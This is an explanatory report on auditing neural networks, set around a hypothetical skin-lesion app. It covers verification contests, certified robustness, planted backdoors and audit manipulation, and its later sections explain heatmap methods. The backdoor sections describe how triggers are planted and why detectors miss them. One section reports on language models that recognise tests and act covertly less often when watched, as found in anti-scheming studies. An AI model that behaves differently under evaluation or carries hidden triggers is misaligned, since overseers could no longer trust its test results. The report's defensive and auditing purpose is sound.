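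No known method can verify robustness quickly for every network. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that none existed, would also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which researchers have sought them for decades.

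*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems whose designer turned logical puzzles into networks. Each input stands for a statement that may be true or false, and the network gives a particular output only if the input values solve the puzzle. A verifier that was fast for every network would therefore be fast for every such puzzle.

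This result concerns the worst case, but verification has become much faster in practice. *Reluplex* introduced a set of problems from ACAS Xu, a collision-warning system for aircraft. Each of the system's 45 networks has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

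### What the verification contests show

VNN-COMP, a contest for neural network verification tools, has taken place every year since 2020. Researchers submit networks and the properties to check, and the organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest contest, whose results the organisers presented in July 2026. It had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks, which ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. Many of the problems concern pointwise robustness. Others concern whether a controller keeps a machine stable, whether a predicted power-grid setting respects the limits of the lines, or whether an estimate rises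 when an input rises. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that combines straight-line limits with branch and bound on graphics processors.

In the 2025 contest, the same tool solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. This figure is weak evidence about large image networks, because 1,080 of the problems came from one set that uses tiny networks. The results for individual sets, including some outside the main track, are more informative.

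| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic-sign networks with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Image networks for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
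| VGG16, for everyday photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The tool settled all 18 problems for VGG16, which has the same input size as the lesion network, so a network's size is no longer always an obstacle to verification. In 2021 Berghoff and colleagues wrote that formal verification works only under very restricted conditions and doesn't scale to large networks and arbitrary inputs. Some of the 18 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, and others to all of them, so the result doesn't mean that a verifier could handle any change to any photograph.

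The transformers were much harder to verify, although they had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply internal values together, and straight lines enclose such products only loosely. This set and the 100-class set also excluded every picture that a simple method could settle, so the results understate how many ordinary pictures a verifier could handle.

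A problem also counts as solved when the verifier finds a counterexample to robustness. The best traffic-sign network in the contest classified 96% of German signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 of the 45 problems on the three networks and proved robustness in none. An auditor who read only "96% solved" in the contest results might think the networks had done well.

Verification methods continue to improve. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe a way to cut away parts of the input region that the verifier has already settled. The tool's developers reported in the 2025 contest that this could reduce running time by more than half when verifying controller stability.

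### Can a proof be wrong?

Verifiers are programs, so they can contain errors. In one set of 50 problems from a 2025 contest, every problem had a hidden counterexample, which made any claimed proof false. Kaulen and colleagues list 12 claimed proofs from the tool NeuralSAT and 18 from CORA. The contest's winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed that set and six of the other 24.

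Rounding causes a less obvious problem. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while a phone or graphics processor rounds after each operation. In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. How they treated such cases changed the results. On the 100-class image networks, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so their results must have conflicted on at least 19. NNV ranked first on this set under the strict rule, which allowed no rounding error, but last when the organisers allowed an error of one millionth and counted 19 of its proofs as wrong.

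NNV's developers also offer a method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and calculates a range that will probably contain the output for another random input. Like a performance test, this can rule out frequent failures but not a successful attack.

For 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample as proof of a rival's mistake only if its input lay exactly within the stated region and one fixed version of the software reproduced the violation exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer rounds numbers. An auditor of the lesion app could avoid most such cases by requiring a margin, such as a proof that p stays above 0.51 when the threshold is 0.5.

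Counterexamples are also easier for an auditor to check than proofs. The auditor can confirm a counterexample by running the network once, but accepting a proof means trusting a complicated program or repeating the work with another one. Kaulen and colleagues list proofs that a simple, independent program can check as a long-term goal for verification tools. Such proofs became more pressing after the 2026 contest, where second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI model write over two months with the programming assistant Claude Code. Its score suggests that it works well, but few people may have read its code closely.

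### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's internals. The app adds random noise to the photograph many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most frequent answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can then move the photograph without changing that answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most frequent answer has probability p, the safe distance is

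R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst possible network, which answers "malignant" on one side of a flat boundary and "benign" on the other. If the photograph lies at a distance d from the boundary on the malignant side, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p gives d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker has to move the photograph a distance d before half of the noisy copies cross over. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other network with the same p can lose its majority after a smaller move, so the formula holds for networks of any size and design.

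Nobody knows p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the answer "malignant", the tester can state with 99.9% confidence that p is at least about 0.976, and R falls to 0.49. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get that answer, R is 0.57. The larger sample recovers most of the loss in R, but it requires running the network 100,000 times for one photograph.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and a distance of 0.58 is smaller than it sounds. An attacker who spreads it evenly over 150,528 numbers can change each by 0.58/√150,528, or 0.0015, which is less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The noise typically shifts each number by 64 steps.

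So much noise makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, where a standard network of the same type classifies about 76% correctly. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed version classified 67% correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified for a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, it could certify larger distances, but its accuracy fell to 44%. The loss could be severe for the lesion app, because doctors recognise some melanomas by fine details that noise would cover.

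An auditor also has to check that the app takes the vote, because the certificate doesn't apply to a single run of the network.

### Larger models

Even a modest language model has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 90,000 times as many as the larger transformer in the contest. Researchers have mostly verified small components around such models.

One of the sentence filters in the contest, for example, recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, a question that EU law requires the chatbot to answer truthfully. The designers took such a question, produced many rewordings of it and used a language model to turn each into 30 numbers, which they treated as a point. They drew the smallest box containing these points, and the verifier had to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box. The proof covers the filter's 4,000 parameters but not the language model that produced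 the numbers. The box also contains points that match no sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could type. A new rewording can fall outside the box, so even a successful proof doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise it.

Another method, from Kumar and colleagues (2023), protects a language model against harmful requests that end with meaningless text added to get past the safety filter. The system checks the full request, then the request without its last word fragment, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit d. If the filter flags the original request as harmful and the attacker added no more than d fragments, one of the versions checked is the original, so the system blocks the request. The guarantee holds for a model of any size but doesn't cover rephrased requests.

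The new version of the contest's format can also describe properties that involve two networks at once, as Ladner and colleagues report. With it, the lesion app's maker could try to prove that the compressed network on the phone never differs from the tested one by more than a stated amount. Running the same photographs through both networks can only show that they agree on those photographs.

### From sampled photographs to all photographs

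A pointwise proof covers only one photograph and its close neighbours. If a verifier proves a network robust on 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the auditor can use the same statistics as in a performance test to estimate that the verifier could do so for between 77% and 82% of all photographs from the same population.

A robustness proof for ε = 1/255 covers changes of at most one brightness step per pixel, so it doesn't cover even a second photograph of the same mole. If the phone moves enough to shift the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the mole's edge may change from a dark 60 to a light 180, a difference of 120 steps. The neighbourhoods that verifiers can handle are much smaller than the differences between ordinary photographs.

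The maker could instead have the app certify each patient's photograph as it arrives, since checking pointwise robustness doesn't require knowing the diagnosis. If the answer is constant within a distance ε of the photograph received, and an attacker changed the original by no more than ε, then the original lies within that distance and would have received the same answer. But the contest allowed 100 seconds per picture on a powerful computer, for images with one forty-ninth as many numbers, and many remained undecided. The app would also need a response for patients whose photographs it couldn't certify, such as a referral to a doctor. And a certified answer can still be wrong if the network would have misjudged the original too.

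When a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning, a proof can cover every future input in the operating range. The aircraft networks take in five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write a requirement for a whole range of distances and speeds and prove that the network meets it. In another set of contest problems, the task was to prove that a safety condition holds everywhere in the permitted range for controllers with two to six inputs. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving the condition in six and refuting it in six. The lesion network has no comparable requirement that covers a whole range of inputs.

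### Why fog and blur are hard to specify

Proofs about natural variation need a mathematical description of it. For blur, one could mix the original photograph x₀ with a fully blurred copy B:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · B, for t between 0 and 1

A verifier has to vary only one number, t, which is far easier than varying 150,528 numbers. But the result covers only this kind of blur. When a hand shakes, the direction of the blur depends on the movement, and nearer parts of the skin blur differently from more distant ones. The phone then sharpens and compresses the picture.

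Fog requires information that the photograph doesn't contain. In the usual physical model, a point with brightness J at a distance d appears with brightness

I = J · e^(−βd) + A · (1 − e^(−βd))

where β is the density of the fog and A its own brightness. A verifier for a car's camera would need the distance of every point in the picture. The model also assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere, and it leaves out the drops of water on the lens.

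The contests contain two attempts at more realistic variation, both described by Kaulen and colleagues. In one, a second neural network learned from examples to slant handwritten digits, and the verifier checks every slant that this network can produce within a small range. The winning tool settled all 72 problems and proved 65. These proofs hold for real handwriting only if the second network imitates it accurately, which the auditor would have to test with samples.

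The other set concerns a camera that moves in a room. Its designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan to calculate the range of values each pixel can take during the movement. The same tool proved 94 of 100 problems and refuted five. But the movements are minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, and a hand-held phone moves more than that. The designers also let each pixel vary independently within its range, so the region includes pictures that no camera position would produce, and a counterexample may be one of those.

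### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

The ISO/IEC 24029 series contains the international standards on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a 2021 technical report, gives background on existing methods, as Alagarswamy and colleagues note. It groups them into statistical, formal and empirical methods and describes a common procedure, in which the maker states a robustness goal, plans and carries out the tests, and judges whether the results meet the goal.

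The second part, from 2023, covers formal methods. It describes properties that a developer might want to prove, including stability (the network's answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs) and reachability (which states a system controlled by the network can reach). It also explains how formal methods can be used from design to operation. ISO has since begun work on a third part, on statistical methods.

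Neither published part sets a distance ε or a share of photographs that a network must pass. An auditor can use them to check that the lesion app's maker defined the region before the test, chose a method that suits the network, and reported undecided photographs separately from proven ones. But the maker still chooses the region, and if it picks ε = 1/255 because the verifier can handle that distance, the app may pass even though a slightly different lamp would change its answer. The auditor should therefore ask which real changes the chosen ε represents.

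## Can tampering and misleading test behaviour be detected?

Performance tests and robustness proofs describe the network the auditor received. They can mislead if someone planted hidden behaviour in that network, if the maker deploys a different one, or if the network behaves differently during tests.

### What a classical security audit covers

Much of security can be checked with ordinary audit work. An auditor can check who may change the lesion app's training data and weights, and where each outside component came from. All six organisations that failed the Dutch audit of 2022 had weak access control.

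The maker can also digitally sign its releases by using a secret key to compute a signature from the hash of the weights file. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. A phone that accepts only files with the maker's valid signature will reject weights that a stranger has altered.

The signature identifies who released the file, but not what the signer put into it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that anyone can publish a pre-trained network on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform, and others can download it immediately. If the lesion app's maker starts from such a network, it can record the file's hash and origin correctly and still import whatever the original trainer hid in it.

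### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. One way to plant it is to poison the training data. Suppose an employee at a clinic adds 200 photographs of melanomas to a training set, bringing it to 40,000 photographs. Each added photograph has a small blue dot in the corner and is labelled "benign". Training lowers the error on these photographs too, so the network may learn that a blue dot means "benign". A test on 1,000 ordinary melanomas would show about the same miss rate as if the set had not been poisoned, because none of the test photographs has a dot.

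The auditor could still discover this attack by checking the records. The false labels make up 0.5% of the set, so if the auditor compares 200 randomly chosen labels with the clinics' pathology reports, the chance of finding at least one false label is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. With 600 labels it is 95%. But a single false label looks like a clerical error, so the auditor would also have to look at the photograph and notice the dot. Attackers can use less visible triggers, such as a slight warping of the whole picture.

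Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor's trigger rule enters training only through the labels, a defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples can learn the same rule. The procedure has to learn the rule from examples, so the defender can run it again. An attacker therefore can't use this kind of poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

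In practice, the defender may have no examples of the trigger. An auditor who has never seen a photograph with the blue dot can't reconstruct the rule, and Kaneko's proof doesn't show how to detect a backdoor.

### A backdoor that queries can't reveal

An attacker who controls the training or edits the weights doesn't face this limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can find a few digits to change in any application so that the network approves it, and can sell these changes to applicants.

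A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered network from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Cryptographers likewise assume that people trying to break their codes are limited to efficient algorithms.

The result applies to every classifier if the auditor can only send inputs and read the answers. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but digital signatures and most other modern cryptography depend on it.

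The backdoor uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a routine to the network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. In the lesion app, a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of the photograph's 150,528 colour values and change each by at most one step. Ordinary photographs don't contain valid signatures, and an auditor can't produce one without the secret key. The auditor could therefore test the network for years without finding a photograph on which it differs from the version without the backdoor.

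Access to the weights helps because the 2022 construction doesn't hide the routine. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that anyone who inspects the weights can easily discover it. An auditor who found it would have good reason to reject the network, but still couldn't find a photograph that triggers the backdoor.

### A backdoor that the weights can't reveal

For some simple networks, even complete access to the weights and training data doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output layer. One such network computes

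h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)))

where gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the random weights gᵢ, bᵢ is another random number, and training sets the wᵢ. A positive result could mean "malignant" and a negative one "benign".

The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which contains a pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to a photograph then shifts every gᵢ·x by almost exactly one half, apart from whole numbers, which have no effect on the cosine. Because

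cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

every term in the sum changes its sign. If the terms were 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, their sum changes from 1.0 to −1.0, and "malignant" becomes "benign".

An auditor who could distinguish these weights from untampered random ones could also solve the hard problem of finding a very short step between two points of a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of the same kind of problem. A similar construction for networks that set negative sums to zero relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

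The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that an auditor could prevent this by choosing the seed and requiring proof that the training used it, but they warn that such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. This defence also works only when the client specifies the whole procedure, and many clients hire a supplier because they lack the expertise to do that.

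The theorem also limits robustness verification. If a verifier proves that a network's answer stays the same within a distance ε of a photograph, no trigger within that distance can change the answer, regardless of who trained the network. But a verifier that could quickly complete such proofs for untampered networks of this type would fail on the tampered ones, and would therefore distinguish the two. The theorem rules this out, so a fast verifier must usually fail on the untampered networks too.

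### Attacks and defences since 2022

The lesion network has many trained layers, so the 2022 proof about access to the weights doesn't cover it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports a weakness in the lattice construction that lets people without the key efficiently find stronger alterations.

Their own backdoor works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random, fixed and much narrower than the input, the later layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The attacker's key is a pattern that greatly changes an input when added to it but leaves the network's output almost unchanged.

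The total variation distance between the tampered and honest networks is about √(m/n), apart from slowly growing factors, where n is the number of inputs and m is the width of the first layer. With 150,528 inputs and a width of 1,500, √(m/n) is about 0.1. If the omitted factors were negligible, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could identify the tampered network only about 55% of the time. Such an auditor could find pairs of pictures with nearly identical outputs, but these pairs also exist for honest networks of this type.

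Choudhary and colleagues claim that tampering with ordinary pre-trained image classifiers can be made undetectable if sparse PCA is computationally hard. They tested three detection tools. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that moves inputs into each class and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. It could find a trigger like the blue dot, but it can miss one spread over the whole image. The three tools had an average advantage over guessing of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing. The formal guarantee is that the tampered network is hard to distinguish from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. An auditor who has the hash of the original file would still notice the tampering at once.

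A defender can also check each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, show that a defender can recognise a trigger this way if an efficient algorithm could learn models of that type from examples. They assume that the attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. They also prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. Large neural networks can represent very complicated programs, so the positive result offers no general guarantee for them.

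A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's answers to noisy copies of a photograph, can neutralise a trigger that is small compared with the noise. But an attacker who controls the network can corrupt its answers for all images close to a chosen photograph, so that most of the noisy copies get the wrong answer too.

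Goldwasser and colleagues instead replace the original question with random ones. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number such as 62 and asks for 7 + 62, which is 69, and 5 − 62, which is 43 modulo 100. The program then adds 69 and 43 and returns 12. The user never asks for 7 + 5, so a wrong answer planted there has no effect. At least one of the three answers is wrong about 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³), but a majority vote over many repetitions makes an error very unlikely.

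This method requires a known relationship between the answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody knows such a relationship for photographs of melanomas, so the method can't yet protect the lesion app.

### When the owner can change the model

A maker can deceive an auditor without a backdoor if it can replace the network after the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reports that an algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook. In other cases, platforms repeatedly delayed data they had promised to researchers, or never provided it.

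*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an auditor can prevent such manipulation by choosing questions cleverly. The paper assumes that the model gives yes-or-no answers and that the auditor knows what type of model it is. After the audit, the owner may switch to any other model of that type that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions.

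The auditor measures demographic parity, which compares the share of positive answers in two groups. For the lesion app, this is the share of dark-skin photographs labelled "malignant" minus the share of light-skin photographs given that label. Equal shares would be a poor goal if melanoma were more common in one group, but the auditor can calculate the measure without knowing the correct diagnoses.

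Suppose there are 10,000 possible photographs, 1,000 of dark skin and 9,000 of light skin, and the auditor asks about 500 from each group. The owner can still change the other 500 answers for dark skin, which can move that group's share by 500/1,000, or 0.5. It can also change 8,500 answers for light skin and move that share by 8,500/9,000, or 0.94. The difference between the groups can therefore vary within a range of 1.44, when the largest possible range is 2. The general formula is

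range = 2 − (s₁ + s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the fractions of each group that the auditor asked about. Only the number of questions matters, so no strategy for choosing them can beat a random sample with the same number from each group.

The formula assumes a model flexible enough to give any combination of answers. Godinot and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that can fit any answers to a limited set of questions and remain accurate on the rest, as many large networks can. They also tested simpler models, from linear models to decision trees, on three datasets about people, and found that the more flexible the model, the more its owner could manipulate the result.

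If the owner can't change the model, a random sample has its usual margin of error. The auditor can rule out a change by checking that the network on patients' phones has the same hash as the one tested. If the network runs on the maker's servers, the auditor needs hardware that attests which network is running, or has to repeat the test unannounced with new photographs.

### What each level of access allows

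With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a system and read its outputs. Cen and Alur consider this the minimum for an informative audit. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong because the owner may replace the model and the test may never trigger a backdoor. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and compare black-box access with other levels of access. The table applies their categories to the lesion app.

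| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen photographs | The error rate on a random sample, and individual failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as p | How close the answers are to the threshold |
| White-box | All weights and internal values, and the ability to train the network further | Whether stronger attacks succeed, and whether the file is the approved one |
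| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the maker's own test results | Whether the labels are correct, and whether the maker kept test data separate |

With black-box access, an auditor often can't tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter around it. White-box access lets the auditor study the two separately. Developers that fear theft can let auditors run any calculation on the weights without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. They recommend that auditors disclose what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

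The 2022 theorem shows that white-box access still can't rule out every backdoor. Outside-the-box access can help with the backdoor hidden in random numbers, because the auditor can check how the supplier generated them.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Nobody has to program it to do so, because it can detect signs that a request comes from an evaluation. The lesion network only classifies photographs, but the language model that explains the network's results to patients might detect a test.

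In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. According to the researchers' own post, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the study used 26 evaluations, and o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. OpenAI reports a fall from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

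Some of this improvement may exist only in tests. Apollo Research warned that the models' growing ability to recognise evaluations complicated the results, and OpenAI gave a similar warning. The researchers found that recognising a test made the models act covertly less often, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*.

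Newer models also recognise when they are being tested. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic calls the rates of this evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Auditors who count only the cases where the model mentions a test in its written reasoning will therefore underestimate the rate. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort. Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, so its evaluation awareness is harder to detect.

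These findings affect how an auditor should read a perfect score. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and to tell readers to take evaluation awareness into account.

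Suppose the lesion app's language model explains 300 results in a test without contradicting any of them. The 3/n rule puts its contradiction rate below 3/300, or 1%. If the model recognised the test in 41% of the cases and took more care in those, only the other 177 cases would be evidence about normal use, and the limit would rise to 3/177, or 1.7%. If it recognised every case as a test without saying so, the test would set no limit on the rate in normal use.

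Anthropic tried to measure how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with it in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, the model then cooperated with misuse more often, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still behaved better than two unmodified older models. This suggests that awareness distorts some test results much more than others, if the researchers identified the right signals.

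An auditor can look for common and relatively harmless errors in real use, where there is no test for the model to detect. For example, doctors can check explanations that the app has already given to patients. Waiting for enough real cases of rare and dangerous behaviour, such as sabotage, would be irresponsible, so auditors have to rely on staged tests for those.

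## Can explanations of a network serve as audit evidence?

Behavioural tests can miss a fault that appears only in real use or only on a rare input. An auditor who understood how a network reaches its answers could look for such faults directly. Suppose some of the clinics that supplied the lesion app's training photographs had laid a ruler beside every suspected melanoma. The network might then have learned to recognise rulers. It would score well on test photographs from the same clinics but miss melanomas in photographs taken at home, where few patients use a ruler.

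An auditor can use an explanation of a network's answers as evidence only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the network does rather than what a person would expect it to do. It should also be stable, so that small choices made in producing it don't change the result. To clear a network of suspicion, the auditor needs an explanation that can show that a fault is absent, which is harder to get.

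### How the methods explain one answer

Some methods describe the network as a whole, for example by constructing the picture that most strongly activates it. In their 2021 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues consider these methods of little use for understanding an individual answer. Local methods explain one answer at a time by scoring how much each part of the photograph influenced it. The scores usually appear as a coloured heatmap. Berghoff and colleagues sort local methods into three families, based on perturbation, surrogate models and the network's structure.

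Perturbation methods change part of the photograph and run the network again. A tester could divide the lesion photograph into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and cover them with grey, one at a time. If p falls from 0.83 to 0.41 when the grey covers part of the ruler, the ruler probably contributed to the output. But no training photograph contained a grey square, so the square itself may have caused some of the fall. The gradient is the limiting case, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each colour value, and a program can compute it in a single pass.

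LIME, the best-known surrogate method, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one photograph. The tester hides random selections of squares in, say, 1,000 copies and looks for the weights b that make this formula as accurate as possible:

p ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₁₉₆z₁₉₆

Each z is 1 if its square is visible and 0 if hidden. A weight of 0.3 means that showing the square adds about 0.3 to p. The weights depend on how the tester draws the copies and fits the formula.

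Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's structure and works backwards from the output. Suppose a unit's two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum of 4. In the simplest version, LRP passes three quarters of the unit's relevance back to one input and one quarter to the other. It repeats this layer by layer until every colour value has a score R, and the scores add up to the output:

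R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₅₀,₅₂₈ = f(x)

LRP requires access to the weights but much less computation than running the network on hundreds of altered copies of the input. Berghoff and colleagues report that structure-based explanations also do better on a range of criteria, although their co-author Wojciech Samek helped develop LRP.

A gradient describes how the output would change if the input changed slightly, while LRP divides the current output among the parts of the input. The ruler could therefore have a large LRP score even if making it slightly fainter would not change the output. These methods are also not designed to show how regions jointly affect the output. If the network classified an image as malignant only when it contained both a ruler and a dark spot, a heatmap might colour both without showing that the network needed both.

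### Horses, aeroplanes and a copyright tag

Clever Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 because he seemed to do arithmetic, when he was really reading his master's behaviour. Researchers have named a class of faults after him, in which a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. Two classifiers trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. For one of them, the LRP heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag sharply lowered that classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

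That classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically, rather than a deep neural network. The deep network in the same study relied mainly on the horse and rider, and removing the tag hardly affected its output. But to recognise aeroplanes, it had learned to use the border that the software added to make each picture square. This border was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures, because the sky reached the edges. The network's output changed strongly when the researchers padded the pictures differently.

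Deep networks can learn the horse tags too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG16 network trained on the same collection. Its method calculates a range of explanations instead of one, and the tag remained highly relevant even at the low end of the range. Two deep networks trained on the same pictures can therefore differ in whether they rely on the tag, so an auditor can't infer a network's faults from the data alone and has to examine the released network. In medicine, Berghoff and colleagues mention classifiers that recognised pneumonia by the word "portable" on X-rays. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave bed, so the word correlates with disease.

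These discoveries are the strongest argument for using explanations as audit evidence. If the test pictures carry the same tag as the training pictures, an ordinary test can't expose a network's reliance on it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a heatmap can reveal it, in the extreme case from a single picture.

A person still has to look at the right heatmap and understand it. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes in the collection by hand and overlooked the padding. They noticed it only after developing SpRAy, a program that groups heatmaps by similarity. For the horse classifier, SpRAy produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. Grouping makes it practical to check thousands of heatmaps, but it can miss a fault that leaves no distinct pattern.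 Heatmaps that look harmless are therefore weak evidence that a network has no such fault, and they are no evidence that it has no backdoor, because ordinary photographs don't contain the trigger.

### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing without being faithful to the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network, which could only memorise the labels. A faithful method should produce very different heatmaps for these networks than for the one trained normally.

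Gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, the method BSI's project applied to its traffic-sign network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. An auditor shown such a heatmap for the lesion app would see a neatly outlined mole and might wrongly conclude that the network had examined the mole's border.

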